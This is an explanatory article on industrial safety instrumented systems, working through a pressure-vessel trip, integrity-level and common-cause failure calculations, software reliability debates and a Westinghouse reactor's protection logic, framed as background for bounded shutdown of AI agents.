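# Safety instrumented systems and bounded automatic action: shutdown and delegated authority in nuclear plants and aviation, and what carries over to AI agents

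## What is a safety instrumented system, and what makes an automatic action bounded?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and actuators that monitors a hazardous process and brings it to a safe state when a measured value crosses a preset limit. Refineries, chemical plants and gas terminals use these systems to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. An SIS is separate from the equipment that runs the plant, and when it acts, it takes one action that engineers chose in advance. Nuclear reactors and aircraft have automatic protection based on related ideas but governed by different rules. Their operators also rely on trained people, who have limited power to override that protection.

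*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, uses process plants, escalators and railways as models for thinking about how to stop AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions. Whether the comparison holds depends on the details of what plant engineers build, and a single pressure vessel is enough to show most of them.

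### From sensor to valve

A steel vessel in a hypothetical plant receives gas through a feed pipe and passes it on to the next stage. The pressure is normally about 10 bar, about ten times that of the atmosphere, and the vessel can withstand 18 bar. (All figures for this vessel are illustrative.) If the outlet blocks while gas keeps arriving, the pressure rises until something breaks.

The defence is a high-pressure trip. A trip is an automatic shutdown or protective action that starts when a measured value reaches a limit called the setpoint, here 14 bar. The trip has three parts. A pressure transmitter on the vessel turns the pressure into an electrical signal. A logic solver, which may be a simple relay or a purpose-built safety computer, compares that signal with the setpoint. When the pressure reaches 14 bar, the logic solver closes the final element, a shutdown valve in the feed pipe.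 Engineers call each such chain, built against one hazard, a safety instrumented function, and a plant's SIS usually has many.

A weakness in any one link can defeat the whole system. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes actuators as frequently the least reliable part of a trip, and warns against assuming that a valve built to throttle a flow can also shut it off. Sensors have a subtler weakness: they may measure the wrong thing. In a stirred chemical reactor, HSE prefers measuring the torque on the agitator to measuring its shaft speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns at the right speed. The guidance is undated, and old enough to describe parts of the main international standard as still in draft, so it is not a guide to current standards, but the reactor example still applies.

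A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the protective action. HSE calls operation low-demand if demands come no more than once a year, and high-demand if they come more often. The vessel's trip is low-demand and might wait decades to be needed, so its faults are hard to notice. When an ordinary pressure controller breaks, the pressure wanders and someone sees it within minutes, but a seized shutdown valve looks exactly like a working one until a demand occurs. Engineers therefore rate such a trip by its probability of failing on demand and test it at intervals.

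### Why the trip stands apart from the control system

The plant already has a basic process control system, which measures the vessel's pressure and moves a valve in response. Using this system to close the shutdown valve as well would save a transmitter, a computer and a lot of cable.

The control system is itself one of the likelier causes of the emergency. Suppose its transmitter sticks at 9 bar. The controller opens the feed valve further to bring the pressure back up to 10, the true pressure passes 14, and a trip wired to the same transmitter still receives a reading of 9. The same fault has raised the pressure and disabled the trip. HSE therefore advises analysts to count control system failure as a possible cause of a hazard and to give the control system no credit as a safeguard. A second transmitter also lets operators compare the two readings and catch a fault in either before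 it matters.

Putting control and safety in separate boxes is not enough, because two systems that share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance crew can still fail together. HSE wants the designer to define how each system stays independent wherever they share anything. Commercial pressure works against separation, because suppliers sell control and safety as one integrated package. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, calls separation a "fundamental requirement". Its guidance is meant to help plant owners who buy such packages judge whether the systems stay separate from purchase through to maintenance.

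Separating the safety system from the control system does not protect it from direct attack. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

### Safe states and the loss of power

The safe state is the condition in which the hazard is under control. For the vessel, this means the feed valve is shut and no more gas is coming in. Because this state is simple, engineers can build the trip to be fail-safe, meaning that a fault or a loss of power leads to the safe state.

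The usual method is "de-energize to trip". Compressed air holds the shutdown valve open against a strong spring, and the logic solver keeps a small current flowing to maintain the air supply. To trip, the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. A broken wire, a dead power supply or a burst air hose therefore shuts the valve just as an overpressure would. Perez notes that this arrangement is the dominant industry practice, though the process-industry standard does not require it. Its drawback is the spurious trip, a shutdown when none was needed.

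Some hazards can't be made safe by removing power. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating a plant or removing its power, from active protection, which needs continued effort, such as injecting a chemical to halt a reaction or pumping emergency cooling water. An active system can't protect the plant if it loses electricity, so its backup supplies count as part of the safety system, and HSE expects them to have matching integrity. Engineers call a design fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Aircraft flight controls are the clearest example, since they have no safe "off" position in the air. HSE does not use the term, but active protection has to meet nearly the same requirement.

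### Four things fixed in advance

The vessel's trip is a bounded automatic action because its designers set its trigger, extent, duration and reset before the plant ran.

The trigger is a reading of 14 bar at the trip's own transmitter. The extent is one valve moving from open to shut. The logic solver has no connection to anything else, so even a wildly wrong reading can only close that valve. As for duration, the valve stays shut until somebody resets it, even after the pressure falls back to 10 bar.

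HSE says trips should not reset themselves unless the designer can justify it. In the vessel example, pressure falls because the valve has closed. If the valve then reopened by itself, gas would flow towards the same blocked outlet and the cycle would begin again. Makers of machinery follow a similar rule for emergency stop buttons. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that under the international standard ISO 13850, the machine must not be able to run again until a person resets the stop.

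In some legitimate exceptions, the system resets itself. A protective interlock, which blocks a dangerous command such as opening a hatch on a pressurised vessel, releases on its own once the condition clears. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes a monitored stop for robots that share a workspace with people. The robot halts when a worker enters its space, keeps its power on, and may resume without anyone pressing a button once the sensors confirm that the space is empty. The action is still bounded, because its designers fixed the condition for restarting. Self-reset seems tolerable here because a sensor can confirm that the space is empty, whereas a pressure transmitter cannot confirm that someone has found and cleared a blocked outlet.

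The ordinary pressure controller on the same vessel recalculates many times a second how far open the feed valve should be, anywhere from closed to fully open, based on the present error, the recent past and an engineer's tuning. Nobody could write down in advance what it will do on a given day. The trip has only two outputs, and an engineer can exercise nearly all of its behaviour by feeding in a signal above 14 bar and watching the valve. This simplicity is a large part of why people are willing to trust it. HSE favours simple technical solutions over complex ones for protection, and its guidance treats direct process control by an "expert or other deductive or learning system" as a novelty that needs its own risk assessment. The drawback of the trip's simplicity is that it closes the valve at 14 bar even when that is the wrong thing to do.

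### The layers around the trip

A trip is rarely the only protection, and preferably not the first. The International Electrotechnical Commission, whose standards govern much of this field, advises that an inherently safe process is usually the best way to achieve safety (IEC, 2017). For example, a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure its feed could deliver would need no high-pressure trip. Where an inherently safe process is impossible or impractical, engineers add protective layers, each meant to catch what the previous one missed.

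| Layer | When it acts in the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Around 10 bar | The controller adjusts the feed valve |
| Alarm and operator | 12 bar | A person finds the cause or cuts the feed by hand |
| Trip | 14 bar | The shutdown valve closes and stays closed |
| Relief valve | 16 bar | A spring-loaded valve lifts and vents gas to a safe place |
| Containment | After a leak or rupture | Walls and barriers limit the spread |

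Only one of these layers relies on a human decision in the moment, and regulators credit it with a modest reduction in risk. HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action on demand. With exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training, a plant might claim 1 in 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same 1 in 10 figure as a threshold. An alarm with its operator counts as a low-integrity function if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, and anyone who claims more must treat it as a safety instrumented system.

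For an ordinary control system, HSE allows a claim of no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If each such failure raised the vessel's pressure, and operators responding to the alarm dealt with nine in ten, the trip would have to act on this cause about once a century. But alarms often take their readings from the control system. If the stuck transmitter from earlier also feeds the alarm, no alarm sounds, and the trip has to act every 11 years or so. The layers' risk reductions multiply only to the extent that the layers are independent. The relief valve is useful largely because it works by the force of the gas against a spring and needs neither signal nor software.

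### Stopping in the right order

Closing the feed valve makes the vessel safe at once, but many processes cannot safely be stopped so abruptly. Perez explains that a running plant keeps heat, pressure and half-reacted material under control, and that cutting the power without accounting for them can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. He calls the alternative a sequenced shutdown.

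In some chemical reactors, the reaction gives off heat, which stirring and cooling water carry away. Cutting all the power would stop the stirrer and the cooling pump while the reaction kept heating the vessel. It would be safer to stop the incoming chemicals first, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has died down, and then switch off the motors.

Machinery standards describe this difference with three stop categories, as defined here by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment. A category 0 stop removes power from the machine's actuators immediately, and whatever was moving coasts or drops to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then removes it. A category 2 stop keeps the power on throughout, as in the robot's monitored standstill. These categories apply to machines, not chemical plants, but for both the question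 is whether the equipment needs power to stop safely. ISO (1996), a since superseded edition of the emergency-stop standard, required that stopping a machine create no additional hazards. It allowed a predetermined shutdown sequence, and it allowed auxiliary equipment such as brakes and magnetic clamps to keep running meanwhile.

American law makes similar allowances. Perez points out that when a federal court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, the statute provides for stopping it "in a safe and orderly manner", and that federal process-safety rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". An automatic sequence of ten steps can be as bounded as a single valve closure if its designers have fixed the steps, their order and the condition for moving from one to the next. But the sequence can fail at more points, and it depends on power and working equipment for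 longer.

### Which rules apply where

The process industries mainly follow two international standards. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general, and manufacturers of safety devices work to it. IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants and is meant for the people who design, assemble and use complete safety instrumented systems. According to IEC, its purpose is to ensure that such a system can be "confidently entrusted to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process". The standard covers the system from first concept to decommissioning and grades each safety function by integrity level, a measure of how reliably the function must work.

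IEC 61511 covers industries including chemicals, oil and gas, pulp and paper, pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and "non-nuclear power generation". Nuclear plants therefore fall outside it and have their own standards and regulators. Aircraft must meet airworthiness rules, which aviation authorities enforce through certification. A lesson from an automatic shutdown at a refinery may well hold for a reactor or an airliner, but no shared standard makes it apply there.

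IEC 61511 is not law by itself, even within the process industries. IEC gives precedence to a government's own process-safety regulations where they exist. In Britain, HSE treats the standard as relevant good practice. HSE's *Discipline guidance* for assessing the safety reports of major-hazard sites accepts an equivalent standard, including a company's own, if the report shows a direct link between each safety system and the hazard it guards against. IEC also doesn't specify whether the designer, supplier, owner or contractor must carry out its requirements, and it places no direct requirements on the individual operator or maintenance worker. Those duties come from national law and each plant's own safety planning.

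## How reliable must a shutdown be, and how is that worked out?

A trip must be reliable enough to reduce the frequency of an accident to a level the owner and the regulator will tolerate. Engineers calculate the required risk reduction by dividing how often the accident would happen without the trip by that tolerable frequency.

On the pressure vessel, a stuck transmitter that also feeds the alarm creates a need for the trip about once every 11 years. Suppose the company will tolerate one rupture from this cause in 10,000 years and takes no credit for the relief valve. The trip must then cut the risk by a factor of about 900, so it may fail no more than once in 900 demands. If the alarm had its own transmitter and operators dealt with nine emergencies in ten, a factor of about 90 would be enough. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which draws on the engineering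 of aircraft and nuclear systems, calls the tolerable figure a social and political issue that depends on who carries the risk and who benefits.

The standards sort the required risk reduction into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. For a low-demand trip, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the chance that the trip fails when a demand arrives at a random moment.

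| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel needs a SIL 2 trip in the first case and a SIL 1 trip in the second, so giving the alarm its own transmitter lowers the required level by one. Each level covers a range, so a trip that fails once in 150 demands is SIL 2 but still falls far short of the one in 900 that the vessel needs in the first case. The level applies to the complete safety function, from sensor to valve, so a "SIL 2 transmitter" is at most a part that could be used in a SIL 2 function.

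### Half the test interval

Some dangerous faults are detected immediately, and technicians repair them within hours or days. Faults that stay hidden, such as the seized valve or a transmitter stuck at 9 bar, matter most in the calculation. Let λ be the rate of these dangerous undetected failures, and τ the interval between proof tests, the periodic tests that reveal them.

Just after a test, the probability of a hidden fault is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is almost exactly λt. It climbs in a nearly straight line to λτ, and then the next test finds any fault and returns the probability to zero. The average height of a straight line from zero to λτ is half its final height:

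PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, explains the half differently, by noting that a fault starting at a random moment goes undiscovered for half a test interval on average.

Suppose the vessel's transmitter has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 114 years, and technicians test it once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its PFDavg is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, so it would fail to respond to about one demand in 230. On average, the transmitter is unable to respond for 38 hours a year. Nearly every year has no such outage, but in a rare year one may last six months.

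This makes the number hard to check from experience. Lundteigen and Rausand find in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a component with twice this failure rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A technician could maintain it for a whole career and never see the fault. A site with 25 such components would find a failure about every two years, so useful failure rates have to come from large populations of similar equipment.

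Testing twice as often halves the PFDavg if the test finds every fault, but few tests do. Moving a shutdown valve part of the way, for instance, shows that it isn't stuck but not that it seals. If the yearly test finds 90% of dangerous faults and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years, the missed 10% contributes 4.4 × 10⁻³ by itself. That is as much as the entire original figure, and the total nearly doubles to 8.3 × 10⁻³. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls the failures that the test misses "residual" and gives them their own term in its spreadsheet formulas.

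When each part is fairly reliable, the probability that the whole function fails is roughly the sum of the failure probabilities of the sensors, the logic solver and the valves. The vessel's trip is allowed to fail in about 1.1 of every 1,000 demands, but its single transmitter alone is four times as likely to fail. The designer could test the transmitter every few weeks or buy a better one, but designers usually fit more than one.

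### Two channels, three channels and common cause

When a system has several channels, engineers must decide how many have to agree before the plant stops. They write the rule as MooN, meaning M out of N. In a 1oo2 arrangement, either of two transmitters can trip the plant, so the protection fails only if both fail. In 2oo3, two of three must agree, so the protection fails if any two fail.

If the channels fail independently, the probability that both channels of a 1oo2 pair have failed by time t is (λt)². Averaged over the test interval τ, this is (λτ)²/3. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* that software packages often square the single-channel average instead, which gives (λτ)²/4, and that this result is too optimistic. Technicians test both channels on the same day, so each channel's probability of having failed peaks at the same time, just before the next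 test. A 2oo3 arrangement contains three pairs that could fail, so its average is three times that of a 1oo2 pair, or (λτ)².

A second transmitter would improve the vessel's protection by less than the factor of about 170 that these formulas give, because of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a sudden shock, which disables the channels together, from a shared stress such as heat, humidity or vibration, which wears them out over time. A technician can cause a common-cause failure by calibrating every transmitter against the same faulty gauge.

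The simplest model treats a fixed fraction β of dangerous failures as common to all the channels. Those failures behave like the failures of one extra component that nothing backs up, with a rate of βλ. They add the single-channel formula back in, scaled down by β:

1oo2: PFDavg ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

2oo3: PFDavg ≈ (λτ)² + βλτ/2

Lundteigen and Rausand also multiply λ in the first term by (1 − β). Leaving out that factor, as Groot does for 1oo2, slightly overstates the answer.

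With β at 5%, the common-cause term for the vessel's transmitters is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Independent failures add 0.26 × 10⁻⁴ for 1oo2 and 0.77 × 10⁻⁴ for 2oo3. The totals are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for 1oo2 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for 2oo3, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻³ for a single transmitter. Adding a second transmitter in a 1oo2 arrangement therefore makes the protection 18 times better, rather than the 170 times it would be without common-cause failures.

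Most of the remaining probability of failure on demand comes from common-cause failures, about 90% for 1oo2 and 74% for 2oo3. Lundteigen and Rausand get 87% for a 2oo3 arrangement with the same failure rate and a β, the fraction of failures that are common cause, of 10%. In this model, with a β of 5%, adding channels can reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 20 compared with a single channel. Adding a third transmitter to the 1oo2 pair to make it 1oo3 would lower the probability by about a tenth, whereas halving β would lower it by nearly half. The money is therefore better spent on making the channels different, with another make of transmitter, a separate connection to the vessel or a different technician for each calibration.

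β is also the input engineers know least well, because a plant may run for decades without a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values from operational experience and provides checklists for particular types of equipment. No one knows β precisely enough to justify claiming 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Repairs can also undo the benefit. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a 1oo2 pair, again with a rate of 10⁻⁶ and yearly tests, whose repairs take a month. If the plant keeps running with both channels disconnected, the repairs alone contribute 1.46 × 10⁻³, more than 50 times as much as independent hidden failures. If the healthy channel stays in service, the contribution drops below 4 × 10⁻⁵. Stopping the plant during repairs removes it. The same reasoning applies whenever a trip is bypassed.

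### Missed trips against spurious trips

On these figures, 1oo2 performs better than 2oo3 and needs one fewer transmitter, but 2oo3 is the popular choice because it is less prone to spurious trips. Transmitters also have safe failures, which push a channel towards tripping when nothing is wrong. A broken wire is the classic example in a de-energize-to-trip design. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a design handbook, calculates the time between spurious trips from the rate of these safe failures and the repair time.

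Suppose each transmitter has a safe failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. One transmitter would stop the plant needlessly about once in 57 years. In 1oo2, either of the two can do so, and the interval shrinks to about 29 years. In 2oo3, one false signal is outvoted, and the plant stops only if a second channel also fails safe before technicians repair the first. With a 24-hour repair, the rate is 3λ × 2λ × 24, where λ is now the safe failure rate. That comes to about once in 200,000 years. This number isn't credible either, because if 5% of safe failures affect all the channels at once, the interval drops to about 1,100 years.

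| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Years between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 57 |
| 1oo2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29 |
| 2oo2 | about 9 × 10⁻³ | about 1,100 |
| 2oo3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,100 |

A large plant may have a hundred such functions, so one spurious trip per function every 29 years means three or four needless stops a year if all of them use 1oo2 sensors. With 2oo3 sensors, the plant would stop needlessly about once in 11 years. Each stop loses production, and each shutdown and restart takes the process through conditions that can be hazardous. Requiring both of two channels to agree (2oo2) also prevents most spurious trips, but then a hidden fault in either channel defeats the protection, and the trip is about twice as likely to fail as with a single transmitter. The 2oo3 vote is nearly as reliable as 1oo2 at tripping when needed and nearly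 as good as 2oo2 at avoiding spurious trips. It needs one more transmitter, and technicians can test one channel while the other two continue to protect the process.

Using redundant transmitters does little if the shutdown valve is much more likely to fail than they are. With three voting transmitters and one valve with a PFDavg of 4.4 × 10⁻³, the combined PFDavg is 4.7 × 10⁻³ before counting the logic solver, almost all of it from the valve.

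### Per demand and per flight hour

Aviation authorities use a failure rate instead. For a failure that would be catastrophic, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini say that probability of failure on demand suits a system that acts only when something goes wrong in another system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. They recommend a failure rate for a system that actively controls something dangerous, because its own failure can start the emergency.

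A trip's PFDavg of 10⁻³ can't be compared directly with an aircraft system's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour because the two figures have different units. If the trip is needed once in ten years on average, it will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is about 11 times the aviation target, and most of the safety comes from how rarely the trip is needed. This doesn't apply to flight controls, which are in use throughout the flight. IEC 61508 has hourly bands for functions that work continuously, and 10⁻⁹ per hour is at the strict end of SIL 4.

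Littlewood and Strigini show that aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable. If one system fails catastrophically at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail this way.

### How much testing can show

The most direct evidence for any of these numbers would be a long record without failures. Suppose a trip fails on average once in 1,000 demands. The chance that it handles n demands without failing is 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A record of 3,000 demands without a failure therefore supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the trip fails no more than once in 1,000. In general, the number of failure-free demands needed for this confidence is about three divided by the target probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor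 (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that follows this rule. It requires 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2 and 300,000 for SIL 4, based on the strictest target in each band.

At one real demand per decade, 3,000 demands would take 30,000 years, so engineers have to simulate them. This is practical for the logic of a trip, because a test rig can present thousands of pressure readings in a day. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that sixteen days of testing would be enough to establish even an ultra-low failure rate if a system needs only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer was right. The simulated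 demands must also resemble real ones, or the results won't show how reliable the shutdown would be in the actual plant.

For continuous control, the same rule requires impractically long tests. Supporting 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Daniels and Tudor cite a count of 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide. If all of them flew 3,000 hours a year with the same unaltered software, the demonstration would take 37 years, and a single failure would invalidate it. Butler and Finelli use a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour flight. They find that 10,000 copies would have to be tested for 114 years before one failure would be expected.

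Fixing faults as testing reveals them does not make the method work. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system whose programmers corrected faults as they appeared. The total time on test was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. The common faults appear first, and each later correction takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also give a Bayesian argument that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for some period without failure should give only even odds that it will run for as long again.

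### What an integrity level leaves out

The PFDavg formulas count only hardware that breaks. Software does not wear out, but it can contain design errors from the first day. If three logic solvers run the same faulty program, they will all fail on the same input, so voting among them will not catch the error. Voting also does not help if all three use a setpoint that somebody copied from the wrong drawing. A trip with a calculated PFDavg of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ can therefore still be certain to fail in a situation its designers misunderstood.

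One remedy is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program. This helps, but the versions don't fail independently. In the best-known experiment on this, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran a million test cases through them. The versions failed on an average of 7 in 10,000 inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data in which voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine, which is useful but much less than independent failures would give.

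Because no one can measure very low rates of design error in advance, the standards prescribe how to develop the system. IEC 61508 calls for more demanding methods of specification, review and testing as the integrity level rises. Aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, similarly grades its development objectives, but states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

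Critics doubt that good development methods are sufficient evidence that software is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note that software assurance consists largely of static analysis, such as examining requirements and specifications, whereas failures happen when a program runs. In their 1993 paper, they calculated that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nobody had a prior view of it, the expected chance of success next time is 11 in 12, which is poor reassurance for a system that must almost never fail. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability, and that when they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

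Daniels and Tudor respond that, in nearly 30 years, no fatal or other hull-loss accident in passenger service has been attributed to software that was developed under this guidance and failed to implement its requirements.

 

A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond repair. Bloomfield and Rushby read the history the same way, and both pairs of authors trace the accidents in which software played a part to unsafe requirements. The record is strong evidence for the practice as a whole, but weaker evidence about a new product that differs from its predecessors. It also locates the danger in the requirements, whose faults a PFDavg does not measure and a correct program does not fix. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities "are so often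 wrong".

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical testing of software. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs, so that it works 65,535 times and fails on the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break the conditions this kind of statistical model requires, so they don't count against its proper use. Littlewood and Strigini also published *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. The two sides are closest on simple trips. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may hold for a software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs, and a high-pressure trip that only compares a reading with 14 bar very nearly fits that description.

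## How does a nuclear reactor shut itself down?

A nuclear reactor shuts itself down by cutting the electricity that holds its control rods above the core. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep it going. Operators call this a trip or a scram. It is a de-energize-to-trip design, like the shutdown valve on the pressure vessel, but it uses gravity instead of a spring.

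In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, pumps push water through the core and on to steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. The water in the core stays liquid only because a tank called the pressurizer holds it at 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 154 bar. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes what happens in a Westinghouse-designed reactor when that pressure rises too high.

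### From four sensors to falling rods

Four transmitters measure the pressure in the pressurizer. Each belongs to its own channel, with its own cable route, equipment rack and power supply. In each channel a bistable, an electronic on-off switch, compares the signal with a setpoint of 2,385 psi (164 bar). Its output stays on until the pressure reaches the setpoint, then drops to zero, as it would if the channel lost power.

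The four bistables feed two logic trains, A and B, which are separate, complete copies of the vote-counting circuit. When two of the four channels have dropped out, each train stops the current to a coil on its own reactor trip breaker, a large switch in the power supply to the rods. Without current, the coil releases a latch and a spring throws the breaker open. The two breakers sit one after the other on the same supply line, so either can cut the power to every rod.

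According to *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, a technical summary of the reactor protection system, 40 to 60 clusters of rods then drop into the core. The fall takes two or three seconds.

High pressure is one of 16 trip signals in that summary. Others include excessive power, a rapid change in power, low coolant flow and low water in a steam generator. Votes are counted separately for each signal, so a high pressure reading in one channel and a low flow reading in another do not add up to a trip. But one accident usually sets off several signals. If a control system fault pulls rods out of the core at full power, for example, the water's temperature and pressure rise, as does its level in the pressurizer, and each has its own trip. This provides protection if all four pressure transmitters are wrong in the same way, which voting would not detect.

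### When one channel is out of action

The 2oo3 voting arrangement has a weakness during maintenance. Technicians usually test a channel by putting it in the tripped state, so a false signal from either of the other two stops the plant. NRC's *Reactor Protection System*, a text on reactors made by Combustion Engineering, explains that a fourth channel removes this problem because technicians can bypass the channel under test and still have a 2oo3 vote among the rest.

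| Condition of one channel | Vote in force | Further silent failures the trip can withstand | False signals needed to stop the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stuck and unable to trip | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bypassed | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tripped | 1 of 3 | 2 | 1 |

Putting a faulty channel in the tripped state leaves the owner less protected against spurious trips but does not make the public less safe. A stuck channel is worse because it weakens the protection without anyone having decided to weaken it.

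The fourth channel also makes up for a compromise in Westinghouse's design. Combustion Engineering gives the control system its own sensors, while Westinghouse's control system uses some signals from the protection channels. These signals pass through isolation amplifiers, which stop an electrical fault in the control system from reaching the protection channels but don't stop a wrong reading from reaching the control system. A shared transmitter that sticks low can therefore both raise the pressure and disable a channel, as on the pressure vessel. The NRC says the protection system must then withstand one more independent failure. A four-channel system would still have two working channels, which is enough to trip the reactor, but a three-channel system would have only one.

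### Permissives, and why a trip must finish

Some trips make sense only in certain conditions. While a reactor is starting up, very sensitive detectors trip it if they count more than 100,000 neutron pulses a second, because a sudden rise from almost nothing suggests that something is wrong. The same limit would prevent the reactor from ever reaching full power. Reactors therefore have circuits called permissives, which either allow a trip to be blocked or block it automatically when measurements show that the plant no longer needs it.

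An older edition of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how an operator can block one reactor trip during startup. The trip, set at 25% of full power, guards against a runaway increase in power. Once two of the four power detectors read above 10%, a permissive enables a switch that lets the operator block the trip. If the operator forgets, the reactor trips at 25%, which is inconvenient but safe. As power falls, the trip is restored automatically once three of the four detectors read below 10%. IEEE 279, the 1971 engineering standard that the design follows, requires this automatic return for every blocked signal.

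Other permissives work without the operator. Below 10% power, the trips for low coolant flow are off, because a nearly idle core needs little cooling. Between 10% and 39%, the reactor trips if two of the four cooling loops lose flow, and above 39% it trips if one does. Nobody can block the high-pressure trip or the trip at 109% power.

During a trip, power falls as soon as the rods begin to enter the core, and the reading that caused the trip may return to normal within seconds. If the breakers then closed again, the rod mechanisms could catch the rods partway down. The reactor would be in a condition that nobody had analysed, because the accident calculations assume that the rods go all the way in. IEEE 279 therefore requires a protective action to finish once it has begun, and requires a deliberate act by an operator before the plant can return to operation. In the Westinghouse design,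 the relays may recover, but the breakers stay open until somebody closes them.

A later standard, IEEE 603, has the same requirement. In December the NRC (2025) proposed to write the standard's 2018 edition into the regulations. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 30 October 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

### Working backwards from the fuel to the setpoint

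Engineers choose a setpoint by starting from the damage they want to prevent. The trip at 109% power, for example, protects the fuel and the metal tubes, or cladding, that hold it, so engineers start from a safety limit such as the temperature at which the centre of the fuel would melt. Analysts then simulate the accidents that raise power fastest and find the highest reading at which the trip can start and still keep the fuel within its limit. The simulation must include the delay in the electronics and the time the rods take to fall, because power keeps rising in the meantime.

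The result is the analytical limit. In the safety analysis reports that owners of Westinghouse plants of this generation have filed with the NRC, it is commonly 118% of rated power. An instrument set to trip at exactly 118% might really trip at 120%, so the engineers subtract an allowance for each source of error:

| Step | Percentage of rated power |
|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 118 |
| Error in the heat measurement used to calibrate the detectors | −2 |
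| Effect of power shifting between the top and bottom of the core | −5 |
| Drift of the electronics and imprecision of the setpoint | −2 |
| Setpoint | 109 |

Adding the three errors assumes that they all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. If they are independent, it is more realistic to combine them statistically, which gives √(2² + 5² + 2²), or about 5.7 points. The setpoint could then be 112.3%, so keeping it at 109% leaves an extra margin of 3.3 points. NRC guidance accepts the statistical method if the allowance covers 95% of the errors with 95% confidence. Owners have a reason to prefer this method, because unnecessary margin brings the trip closer to normal operation and makes spurious trips more likely. Before the trip, at 103%, another circuit stops the operators and the control system from withdrawing rods any further.

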